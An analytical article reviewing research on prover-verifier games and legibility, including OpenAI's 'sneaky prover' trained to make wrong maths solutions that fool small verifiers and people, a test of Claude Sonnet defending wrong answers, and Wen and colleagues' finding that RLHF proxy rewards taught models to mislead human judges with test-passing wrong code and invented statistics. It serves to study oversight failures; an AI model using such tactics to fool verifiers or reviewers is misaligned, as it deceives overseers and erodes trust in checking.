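Adding the resulting solutions to the verifier's training data generally delayed the collapse in later rounds. But a verifier trained this way was not always more robust against provers explicitly rewarded for wrong answers, so training on accidentally deceptive solutions gives at best partial protection against deliberate deception.

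### How hard the verifiers became to fool

In later rounds of the main experiment, the sneaky prover needed more steps to catch up with the helpful one. This might have been because the two roles interfered with each other rather than because the verifier had improved. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers, which shared no weights with a helpful prover, against the verifiers from five rounds. They used all three rewards and counted the training steps to success. For the two rewards with a sneaky role, an attack succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

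Verifiers from later rounds generally took more steps to fool, as did larger ones. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, attackers trained with either the reward that worked best or the reward for convincingness alone kept succeeding until round 4.

These figures measure how many steps an attack takes, not how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions. An attacker that succeeds after 6,000 steps has fooled the verifier as thoroughly as one that needed 600. For the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, the researchers chose the mix of old and new solutions in the training data by checking whether robustness rose over the rounds, so a rise at that size partly reflects that choice. The result for the verifier a hundredth of the prover's size is better evidence, because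 they reused the same mix without tuning it again.

In another test, they gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem, all from the same round's helpful prover, and checked whether the solution it scored highest was right. The top-scoring solution was right more often in later rounds. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round, so either the verifiers had improved or the solutions had become easier to judge. Either change would serve the project's aims, but only the first would mean that the verifiers had become more robust.

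Training worked similarly for verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One sample solution, to a question about a man's age, begins with many lines promising to define "useful concepts" and "useful notations", gives 3 × 5 as 190, and concludes that the man, who is 45, paid 385 dollars. A verifier that cannot follow the maths can reward only how a solution looks, and this one apparently rewarded padding.

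When the prover and verifier were the same size, training failed in a different way. The provers became good at maths, but their solutions were again hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, but they could not rule out bad settings as the cause of either failure. If their explanation is right, it is a problem for the common practice of having a copy of a model review its work, though they tested only one pair of models of equal size.

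In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee repeated the game with small open models. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and their prover had 7 billion, a much narrower gap than OpenAI's. They also told the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it could avoid it. By round 4, the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data, and they stopped there. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the verifier became harder to fool. But the helpful prover solved only 22.3% of test problems, against 57.0% for the same model trained purely to get answers right. OpenAI's helpful prover also lost accuracy, but less, solving about 60% against 80%.

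An attacker without such training may do much worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is a recent example of an attack by instruction alone.

In that 2026 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 hard science questions in exchanges of up to twelve rounds with a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted 12 of the answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, the verifier accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that chance could explain. Sonnet had no practice against this verifier, whereas OpenAI's sneaky prover had thousands of steps of feedback. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and results from two sets of instructions are weak evidence of the worst that a determined attacker could do.

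Developers have since built verifiers for full mathematical proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) lists a proof's faults before scoring it 1, 0.5 or 0, while OpenAI's small verifier gave only a score. The pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if the verifier accepts it in eight separate readings, because a single reading often misses a plausible error. If each reading missed an error half the time, independently of the others, all eight would miss it in about one proof in 256. But the same model does all eight readings, so a prover trained against it could learn to exploit a weakness they share.

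### From several bad sums to one

A careful reader would reject the sneaky prover's early solutions. One problem from round 0 asks how long John spent on the last of three exams if he took 3 hours in total, the first exam lasted 45 minutes and the second lasted twice as long. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts 3 hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. All three calculations are wrong, and the correct answer is 45 minutes. Another problem, from early in round 1, asks how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after 60% are sold. The solution mostly discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's state of mind, and never reaches the correct answer of 48. The verifier gave both solutions high scores.

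A solution from late in round 3 is much harder to fault. Tom and Jerry are painting rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and splitting the cost of the paint. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150, but then gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons, making each share 100 dollars. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and owe 75 dollars each. Every other step follows correctly from the one before, and rounding up makes sense when buying paint. A reader could catch the error without long division by noticing that 3 gallons cover 1,200 square feet, but would need some reason to check that line.

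Other late errors involve no bad arithmetic. OpenAI gives two sneaky solutions to one problem, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The round 1 solution gets Shawna's age right but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. The round 3 solution works out "three times as old" as 3 × 5, makes Shawna 15, and correctly multiplies by five to make her father 75. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would accept the round 3 solution, because finding its mistake requires going back to the question.

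Kim and Lee give an even neater example from a variant of the game in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution for the verifier. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The sneaky version from round 8 correctly calculates 126 for today but gives that as the answer, leaving out the final addition. The honest version from the same round also stops its working at 126, but then gives the correct total, 168, without showing the addition. A hurried reader might well find the wrong solution more convincing. Kim and Lee present the honest version's brevity as an improvement.

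The trend towards subtlety has exceptions. Another of OpenAI's solutions from late in round 3 counts the days from 1 November to 28 February. It gives November 11 days, subtracts them from February's 28, and gets 14. It later divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, and concludes that 17 trees are needed for firewood, when the correct answer is 8. The verifier scored this solution highly too. All these examples show kinds of error but not how common each kind was, because the researchers picked them.

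For a more systematic measure, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. In the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, the worst portion stayed very bad in every round, while the average over all portions rose. Suppose, for example, that each solution has five parts, each marked 0 (bad) or 1 (good). An early solution with three bad parts averages 0.4 and a late one with a single bad part averages 0.8, but the worst mark is 0 in both. The later solutions still contained serious errors, but in fewer places and with sounder working around them.

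Part of the rise could come from padding, because adding harmless lines to a solution also raises its average mark. Kirchner and colleagues took the low marks for the worst portions as a sign that GPT-4 could still detect the flaw, so solutions that fooled the small verifier did not necessarily fool a larger model that examined them piece by piece.

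## The two tests of those solutions on people

GPT-4 examined each solution in small portions, but a person in a hurry may never reach the faulty line. Kirchner and colleagues tested people in a small pilot and a much larger main study. Only the pilot included solutions from the sneaky prover.

The researchers write in their abstract that as training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The claim about the helpful prover comes from the main study, and the one about the sneaky prover comes from the pilot. The researchers call the pilot "potentially flawed" in an appendix and in the captions of the figures that use it, but not in the abstract.

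| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 75, with 4 later excluded |
| Time limit for each solution | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Schedule | Round by round, over a month | Solutions assigned at random, at most 4 hours of work each |
| Whose solutions people judged | The sneaky prover; a prover rewarded for convincingness alone; a helpful prover trained with a verifier of its own size | The helpful prover; a prover rewarded for correct answers alone; the starting model |
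| Right and wrong solutions | Mix not reported | Balanced |
| Judgements | Not reported | 15,983 |

### What ten people made of the sneaky solutions

People in the pilot at first labelled a "comparatively high" share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly, and this share fell over the rounds. The high starting share matters too, although the fall received most of the attention. If the pilot used solutions from the end of a round, when the verifier could no longer tell them from the helpful prover's correct ones, people with one minute each were still catching many errors that the verifier missed.

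OpenAI says in its summary that the sneaky solutions "initially confuse human evaluators". The word "initially" is hard to reconcile with the pilot, where people did best on the earliest solutions and worse on later ones. The paper also doesn't describe people who were confused at first and then recovered.

### Practice and fatigue

Kirchner and colleagues identify the order of the work as the fault. All ten people judged the solutions from round 0 first, then those from round 1, and so on for a month. A change in their accuracy could therefore be due to the differences between rounds or to the time they had spent on the job.

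People may do better on the later rounds because of practice, which would hide some of the transfer, or worse because they are tired or bored, which would look just like transfer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy fell by 10 percentage points between the first round and the last. Harder solutions might have lowered accuracy by 15 points while practice raised it by 5. Or the solutions might have been no harder to judge, and fatigue might have caused the whole drop. The change in the solutions could therefore have had a larger effect than the measured fall, or no effect.

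Both distortions are plausible. After a few hundred word problems, most people would follow the format faster, and speed matters with a one-minute limit. But people learn less from practice without feedback, and in the main study the researchers did not tell them whether their verdicts were right. If the pilot was run the same way, people could have become faster without becoming better judges. A night's rest would relieve ordinary tiredness, but people might still have been bored after a month of the work.

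An unplanned check in the pilot makes fatigue a less likely explanation for the whole fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions. The same ten people also judged solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, again in round order, and their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. If they had tired badly, their accuracy should have dropped here too, unless these solutions happened to become easier to judge as quickly as the people tired.

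This check is weak, because three rounds may have covered only a small part of the month and ten people are too few to detect a small change. If the changes in individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would extend about 7 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of 5 points.

The same null result bears on accidental deception, because nobody had told this prover to be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues had hoped that people would judge its later solutions more accurately, but concluded that they lacked evidence for this. They also lacked evidence that its later solutions deceived people more. People could have accepted few or many of the wrong answers in every round, since the result concerns only change between rounds.

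The pilot was also the only test that showed people solutions from the training run in which the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers report people's median accuracy on that run's helpful prover's solutions, but the mean for most other comparisons. The pilot's results can't be compared directly with the main study's results for a helpful prover trained against a small verifier, because the people, the time limit and the schedule all differed. The sample solutions are probably better evidence than the accuracy figures that the helpful prover trained against the equally large verifier was hard to follow.

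### What a fall in accuracy could consist of

Even with a perfect schedule, the pilot's accuracy figures would be hard to convert into a false acceptance rate. Accuracy counts both rejecting wrong solutions and accepting right ones, so its meaning depends on how many right and wrong solutions people saw. The paper gives this mix for the main study but not for the pilot.

Eventually during training, fewer than 10% of the sneaky prover's solutions were correct. If the researchers showed people a random sample of these solutions, someone who pressed "False" every time would have scored above 90%, so an accuracy of 80% would be worse than answering "False" without reading. If they showed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the same strategy would score 50%, and 80% would be a good result.

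When half the solutions are right and half are wrong, people's accuracy can fall even if they accept no more wrong solutions than before. Suppose they accept 15% of the wrong solutions in every round, but reject 15% of the right ones in the first round and 35% in the last. Their accuracy drops from 85% to 75% with no change in the false acceptance rate. People might judge this way if weeks of flawed solutions had made them suspicious.

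If every sneaky solution in the pilot was wrong, then every error was a false acceptance and this problem disappears. Some descriptions of the result seem to be based on this assumption. According to the caption of the relevant figure, the flaws became harder for hurried people to spot. That would follow from falling accuracy only if people were accepting more of the wrong solutions.

The question people answered also didn't match the way the researchers marked their answers. In the main study, Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge whether the whole solution was valid and to be lenient about language. But the labels, as in training, depended only on the final number. Someone who followed the instructions and rejected a solution because of its bad reasoning was therefore marked wrong if its final number was right.

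An example task printed with the instructions shows how this could happen. It asks for the total weight of a container and five animals. The proposed solution states that "the pink frog is a green toad", but the problem says only that they weigh the same. The solution then adds six numbers in a long chain of partial sums and reaches the correct total of 260 pounds. A lenient reader would treat the sentence about the frog as clumsy wording, while a strict one with 45 seconds might stop there and press "False".

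This mismatch mainly affects solutions with the right final number. A solution with a wrong final number almost always contains a real mistake, so accepting it is a real error. The labels therefore probably exaggerate how often people wrongly reject solutions, but leave the rate of false acceptances about right. The sneaky prover could make the exaggeration worse by inserting a real flaw and still reaching the right number by luck. Correcting the published accuracy figures for this would require separate counts for right and wrong solutions.

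### Two readings of the fall

Even if the fall was real, and people did accept more of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions in later rounds, it could have happened in two quite different ways.

One explanation is that people and the verifier share weaknesses. Both might be more likely to accept a solution with a tidy layout, for example, or fail to check the step that turns the wording of a problem into a calculation. A prover that learned to exploit these weaknesses in the verifier would then also fool people, even without being trained against them. The image attacks probably worked this way.

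The other explanation is that verifiers filter out blatant errors as they improve. Those errors stop earning a reward, so the prover has to make smaller mistakes, which are harder for anyone to find, including a hurried person. This would be true even if the verifier and the person had no weakness in common.

The early rounds are evidence against the idea that people and the verifier generally share blind spots. The verifier gave a high score to the exam-timing solution, which had three wrong calculations and which most adults would reject after checking one of them. The GPT-4 ratings suggested that later flaws appeared in fewer places, which fits the filtering explanation well.

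Results in an appendix to the paper suggest that style mattered too. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell the sneaky prover's solutions from the helpful one's. They measured the chance that it would rank a random sneaky solution and a random helpful one in the correct order, so 50% is no better than guessing. That chance was close to 100% by the end of the first round but stayed near 50% throughout the last.

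The early sneaky solutions therefore had a recognisable style that later ones lacked. People may have distrusted that style without checking the sums any more carefully than they did later. Their accuracy would then fall once the sneaky solutions began to look normal. This would also be a kind of filtering, but of odd style rather than obvious errors.

Filtering seems the simpler explanation, because it does not require a small language model and a person to resemble each other in any special way. But the evidence for it is indirect, and both processes could have contributed.

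To tell them apart, an experimenter would need the verifier's score and people's verdicts for each solution, including wrong solutions that the verifier rejected. Someone with plenty of time would also need to mark how subtle each error was. The table below gives an invented example with 200 wrong solutions from one round, each judged once by the verifier and once by a person.

| Wrong solutions | Number | People accept, if only subtlety matters | People accept, if blind spots are shared |
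|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts; one subtle error | 80 | 24 | 22 |
| Verifier accepts; several obvious errors | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifier rejects; one subtle error | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Verifier rejects; several obvious errors | 80 | 4 | 8 |

In both scenarios, people accept 25 of the 100 solutions that fooled the verifier and 10 of the 100 that did not. These totals would suggest a shared weakness even if only subtlety mattered. The scenarios differ only when we compare solutions with equally subtle errors. If only subtlety matters, people accept 30% of the subtle errors whether or not the verifier did. If people share the verifier's blind spots, they accept 27.5% of the subtle errors that fooled it and 10% of those that did not.

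GPT-4's ratings of the individual portions would be a cheaper measure of subtlety than a patient human marker's, but a risky one, because the verifier comes from the same family of models. An error that both models tend to miss would be recorded as subtle, even if they missed it only because they share a weakness.

The paper reports averages for each round but not people's verdicts on individual solutions alongside the verifier's scores, so it doesn't show whether the solutions that fool the verifier also tend to fool people. Kirchner and colleagues write that sneaky solutions which are harder for small verifiers to detect are also harder for people to detect, but this describes a trend across rounds. Two quantities that both change over training will be correlated across rounds even if they are unrelated across individual solutions.

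The two explanations have different consequences for someone designing a review process. If filtering is responsible, a patient reader should still catch the errors, so giving people more time is a sensible remedy. If people and the verifier share a habit, such as trusting the first line of working, extra time may help less, because a reader who feels sure of a line has no reason to return to it.

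Filtering also makes the fall in human accuracy less alarming when nobody is attacking the verifier. Suppose a weak verifier passes 50 of 100 ordinary wrong answers and people accept 10% of those, so 5 get through. A hardened verifier might pass only the 10 subtlest, of which people accept 30%, so 3 get through. People are less accurate on the answers they see, but the combined check lets fewer wrong answers through. This no longer holds if a prover trains against the hardened verifier until it can fool that verifier again, because all 100 wrong answers may then reach people, who would accept 30 of them.

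### The larger study, without the sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues fixed the pilot's worst faults in the main study. They assigned solutions to people at random, gave each person a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, and limited each person to four hours of work to prevent learning and fatigue. People made 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 each. Even if the total were split evenly across ten stages of training, each stage would have about 1,600 judgements, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 2 percentage points if the judgements were independent.

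The researchers showed people one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, so they could only use problems that the prover sometimes solved and sometimes failed. In each round, they excluded about a third of the problems because the 128 sampled solutions were either all right or all wrong. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the problems that the prover could never solve, where a reviewer would see only wrong answers and a human check would matter most.

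They also excluded four people whose verdicts were statistically no better than guessing. This makes little difference to the averages. If the other 71 people scored 80% and these four scored 50%, including them would lower the average to 78.4%. Still, the figures leave out about one recruit in twenty, which matters when using them to predict how a real workforce would do.

The clearest result was that people judged solutions more slowly and less accurately after the prover was trained with rewards only for correct answers. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, which imitated derivations written by people. The trained prover's solutions were longer and often worked through the same problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. People's performance declined most on the problems that the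 prover solved least reliably.

In OpenAI's summary, people made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The news site The Decoder reported the same ratio but for a different comparison, between the hard-to-read solutions and those produced by the new training method. The ratio might be similar there, because the final helpful prover's solutions were as legible as the starting model's.

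The ratio doesn't show how many of the additional errors were false acceptances. Suppose people judge 100 right and 100 wrong solutions, and at first make 20 errors in each group. If they later reject 60 of the right solutions because they can't follow them, and still accept 20 of the wrong ones, their errors double from 40 to 80 even though they accept no more wrong solutions than before. Careful people might well be more inclined to reject a solution they can't read.

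The size of the loss also depends on where training stopped. People saw solutions that this prover wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier, when the prover was less accurate but its solutions were easier to follow, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

With the helpful prover, by contrast, people judged solutions more accurately over successive rounds and spent less time on the ones they judged correctly. By the end, legibility had returned to the starting model's level, while the prover solved many more problems than that model. According to OpenAI, the method kept half of the gain in problem-solving that training for correct answers alone had produced.

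### Does better legibility tell us about attacks?

People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge as training went on, even though the training used no feedback from people. This is good evidence that some of what helps a small verifier judge a solution also helps a person.

This does not clearly support the pilot's finding. If a small verifier and a person find the same things clear, a wrong solution that imitates those features might convince both. But a clear layout, such as one calculation per line, makes mistakes easier to find as well as making the solution easier to trust, so it could raise or lower the number of wrong answers that people accept.

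The main study's accuracy figures combine right and wrong solutions, so they don't show which effect was stronger. Suppose half the solutions are right, and people at first accept 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. After training they accept 95% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 85%, even though they accept more wrong solutions than before. The same rise could just as easily come from people rejecting more of the wrong solutions.

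The wrong solutions in the main study were also not attacks in the strict sense. The helpful prover's reward discouraged it from writing convincing wrong answers, so its wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes. These, like the starting model's mistakes, would have been a useful matched control for the sneaky prover's solutions, but the controls and the attacks were tested in different studies. Ten people judged the attacks with a minute each, and 75 people judged the controls with 45 seconds each, so subtracting one result from the other would mix the effect of the attack with the effects of every other difference between the studies.

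The main study therefore supports the claim that training against a small verifier can make a model's solutions easier for people to assess. The claim that sneaky solutions increasingly fooled people still depends on a test of ten people that did not control for order. Kirchner and colleagues called for more extensive tests on people.

### The follow-ups in 2026

Two papers from 2026 studied legibility, and both measured it with models. Kim and Lee designed their two-model variant of the game to avoid the loss of accuracy. A "translator" rewrites a "solver's" solutions for the verifier but must keep the solver's final answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division.

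Translating the solver's solutions barely changed their accuracy on test problems, which was 57.0% before and 56.9% after. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee judged legibility by reading sample outputs, which they found shorter and better structured as training went on, but they did not test it on people.

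Tests on people would be especially useful for this design because the solver was wrong on 43% of problems, and a faithful translator turns those wrong answers into tidy explanations. The reward only partly discourages this. When the solver is wrong, a rewrite that scores slightly above average with the verifier earns more than one that scores far above average, but one that scores below average earns the least because it receives a fixed penalty. A translator could therefore learn to make wrong answers moderately convincing. It is unknown whether a hurried reader would find the error more easily in the tidy version or in the solver's original.

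In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied reasoning traces, the working that large models write before they answer. They collected more than 84,000 traces from 12 openly available models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles of a law school entrance exam.

To measure legibility, they showed a small model longer and longer portions of a correct trace, starting from the beginning, and asked it to finish the problem each time. A trace scored well if the small model could reach the right answer from many of these portions, not only from those that included the last few lines. They called this measure transfer utility, where "transfer" means passing on useful reasoning and is unrelated to attacks. Models that solved more problems tended to produce slightly less useful traces,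 but the relationship was weak.

They then asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct, which is closer to the task Kirchner and colleagues gave people. Some wrong traces contained natural mistakes. In others, a larger model had secretly inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion in the same confident tone. Nobody trained the larger model against the judges, so these traces are tampered examples rather than optimised attacks.

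Roytburg and colleagues separately reported two measures that the human studies combined. Precision is the share of traces flagged as wrong that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the judge flagged. The false acceptance rate is 100% minus recall, so a judge with a recall of 70% accepts 30% of the wrong traces.

The table shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a large model's transfer utility and the performance of one small judge, Phi-3-Mini. A positive number in the recall column means the judge accepted fewer wrong traces from models with more useful reasoning.

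| Problems | Wrong traces | Association with precision | Association with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Tampered | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Competition maths | Natural mistakes | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Logic puzzles | Tampered | 0.82 | −0.32 |
| Logic puzzles | Natural mistakes | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Graduate science | Tampered | 0.77 | −0.36 |
| Graduate science | Natural mistakes | −0.31 | −0.69 |

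In mathematics, more useful reasoning was associated with fewer false alarms and fewer false acceptances. With the tampered logic puzzles, it was associated only with fewer false alarms, since the recall figure of −0.32 is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. In science, none of the associations with the judge's overall performance remained after adjusting for trace length. The researchers suggest that the small judges lacked the facts they needed, which clear reasoning could not supply.

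These comparisons cover a dozen existing models, none of them trained to be legible to a weaker judge. Still, they give a case in which reasoning that was easier for a weak judge to use did not reduce the share of tampered answers it accepted. The same could have happened in the main study by Kirchner and colleagues, which reported only overall accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues did not have people judge correctness. They warn that what is legible to a small model may differ from what is legible to a person, and recommend studies of reviewers working with realistic limits on time and expertise.

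## Models trained on a proxy for human approval, and the dispute over the result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people under more realistic limits, giving them minutes to judge each answer and the means to check it. The answers came from a model before and after training on a proxy reward, an automatic stand-in for human approval. Nobody asked the model to deceive, and unlike the sneaky prover, which was rewarded for being wrong, it was rewarded for any answer the proxy approved, right or wrong.

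People accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after training. Wen and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, as a finding about standard training methods. Other researchers then examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. Most of their objections concern how the misleading answers came about rather than whether they fooled people.

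### Two tasks and three rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common late stage in training a language model, usually uses a reward model as its proxy for human approval. An output can be correct, win the approval of a person with limited time, or score well on the reward model, but only the reward model's score affects the training. Wen and colleagues suspected that a reward model learned from people would inherit their weaknesses, so a language model that exploited it would also fool people whose verdicts the language model had never received.

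One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,800 words. The researchers kept two of the four possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

They trained the reading model in two runs. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, which an earlier research project had collected without a time limit. The other used a general reward model, trained on almost 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see the outputs of two models and pick the better one.

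The other task was competitive programming. Problems had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. There were too few human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how their own judges worked in a pilot. The judges mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers copied this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, ranked by how many of the untrained model's programs passed them.

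The reading task used Llama 2 and the programming task used DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. Both models first learned the answer format from examples. Their outputs after this step, before any reinforcement learning, were the control.

### Who judged, and for what pay

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the reading task and 20 to judge the programming task, then dismissed those who did badly on ten trial items, for example by agreeing blindly with the model or submitting comments that read like ChatGPT's. The 35 remaining reading judges were freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The 10 remaining programming judges were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. Because of this screening, the judges were probably harder to fool than an average group of paid raters.

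Judges on the reading task had 3 minutes for each answer and could see the passage. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 750 words in that time, a fifth of the passage, so judges had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. Judges on the programming task had 10 minutes and could write their own tests and run the program.

Everyone chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as rejection.

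Judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for any other verdict. For programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict with 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict with 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence. The program scale encourages judges to overstate their confidence. A judge with an even chance of being right earns $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage judges from staying undecided, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. But the scale pays the same for accepting a good program as for rejecting a bad one, so it shouldn't push judges towards acceptance.

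The researchers sampled 250 questions for each dataset. The model answered 100 of these correctly both before and after training, and 100 incorrectly both times. On the other 50, training changed whether its answer was correct. The researchers then reweighted the overall results to match the natural proportions of these groups. Judges never saw the same question twice and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

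The false acceptance rate covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting. The sneaky prover's test on people lacked this kind of matched control. The match is especially close for reading, where each question had only two options. Both versions must therefore have chosen the same wrong answer, and they differed only in how they argued for it.

### How many more wrong answers people accepted

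| Setting | False acceptance rate, before and after | Overall error rate, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the transfer effect is large, at 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. After training, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by guessing at random.

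The reported decimals overstate the precision of each effect size. If each output got one independent judgement, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 11 to 38, 10 to 37 and 5 to 32 points. The two baselines for reading also differ by almost 6 points, although the same untrained model wrote the answers for both.

A little arithmetic shows where the extra approvals went. An accepted right answer adds to the approval rate, a rejected right answer adds to the error rate, and an accepted wrong answer adds to both. Therefore

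*A* + *E* = *C* + 2*W*

where *A* is the share of outputs that people approve, *E* the share they misjudge, *C* the share that are correct and *W* the share that are wrong but approved. If *C* stays the same, *W* rises by half the combined rise in *A* and *E*. Out of every 100 outputs, people accepted about 11 more wrong ones in the task-specific reading setting, 8 more in the general one and 14 more for programs.

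Approval of right answers hardly changed in the last two settings and fell by about 5 per 100 outputs in the first. Training therefore helped wrong answers in particular, rather than just making every answer more persuasive or judges more agreeable in general. This may be because the wrong answers had more obvious faults for training to remove.

The error rate rose for 71% of judges in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% for programs, so a few gullible judges don't explain the results either. The average rise was statistically clear for reading (*p* = 0.003 in both settings) and borderline for programs (*p* = 0.049), which had only ten judges.

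People did not put in less effort either. Reading judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. These times are close to the limits, so many judges might have used more time if allowed. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits, so it is unknown how many wrong answers the same people would have caught in half an hour.

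The researchers also trained the models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the proxy rewards, which suggests that the fault lay in the proxies, not in reinforcement learning itself. The reading comparison is less informative than it appears, because the reward did not depend on the argument. The arguments were therefore unconvincing, and judges often chose "not sure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. The programming result is easier to interpret, because judges there became both more confident and better calibrated.

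### Why copying people's shortcuts should help an attack transfer

Wen and colleagues checked how well their two-test proxy imitated the programming judges. The proxy's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, and two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the proxy predicted a judge's verdict nearly as well as another judge did. True correctness predicted people's verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

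The proxy and a person will agree to some extent because both are often right. If that were the only reason they agreed, their correlation would equal the proxy's correlation with the truth multiplied by the person's. The person's was 0.49 and the proxy's cannot exceed 1, so the product could be at most 0.49. The measured correlation was 0.59, so, sampling error aside, people and the proxy tended to make mistakes on the same programs. Their mistakes probably overlap more than the gap between 0.49 and 0.59 suggests, because the proxy is unlikely to be perfect. If its correlation with the truth were 0.6, for example, being right together would account for a correlation of only 0.29.

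A wrong program that fails either of the two easiest tests earns nothing in training, and a judge who writes two or three simple tests would probably catch it too. A wrong program that passes both earns the full reward, and the same judge will often miss it. Training makes wrong programs that pass both tests more common, even though the model never receives judges' verdicts on its programs.

Training can also make a model's programs better at passing simple tests but worse at the task. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of all the tests for the problem but failed the first one a judge wrote. The trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, so the proxy and the judge missed the same kind of failure. Wen and colleagues chose this example, so it does not show how common the pattern is. But the simpler explanation for the sneaky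 prover's later solutions, that training removed the blatant errors and left the subtle ones, does not easily explain it.

Judges also often began by looking for code that might break in unusual cases, such as by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, so this check filtered out fewer of its wrong programs. Those programs also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branching paths. Judges who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and training had prepared the model to write programs that pass such tests.

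On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. It could also contradict itself, defending answer A at length before giving reasons for B. The trained model was more consistent. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and a judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The judge could have checked the statistics against the 3,800-word text in three minutes, but it would have been difficult.

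The source of the proxy may also explain why the small pilot by Kirchner and colleagues found no such effect for the prover rewarded only for convincingness. Their verifier had learned from an answer key, while the proxies here came from people's verdicts and habits, so training against these proxies may better prepare a model to fool people.

### What the critics found in the code

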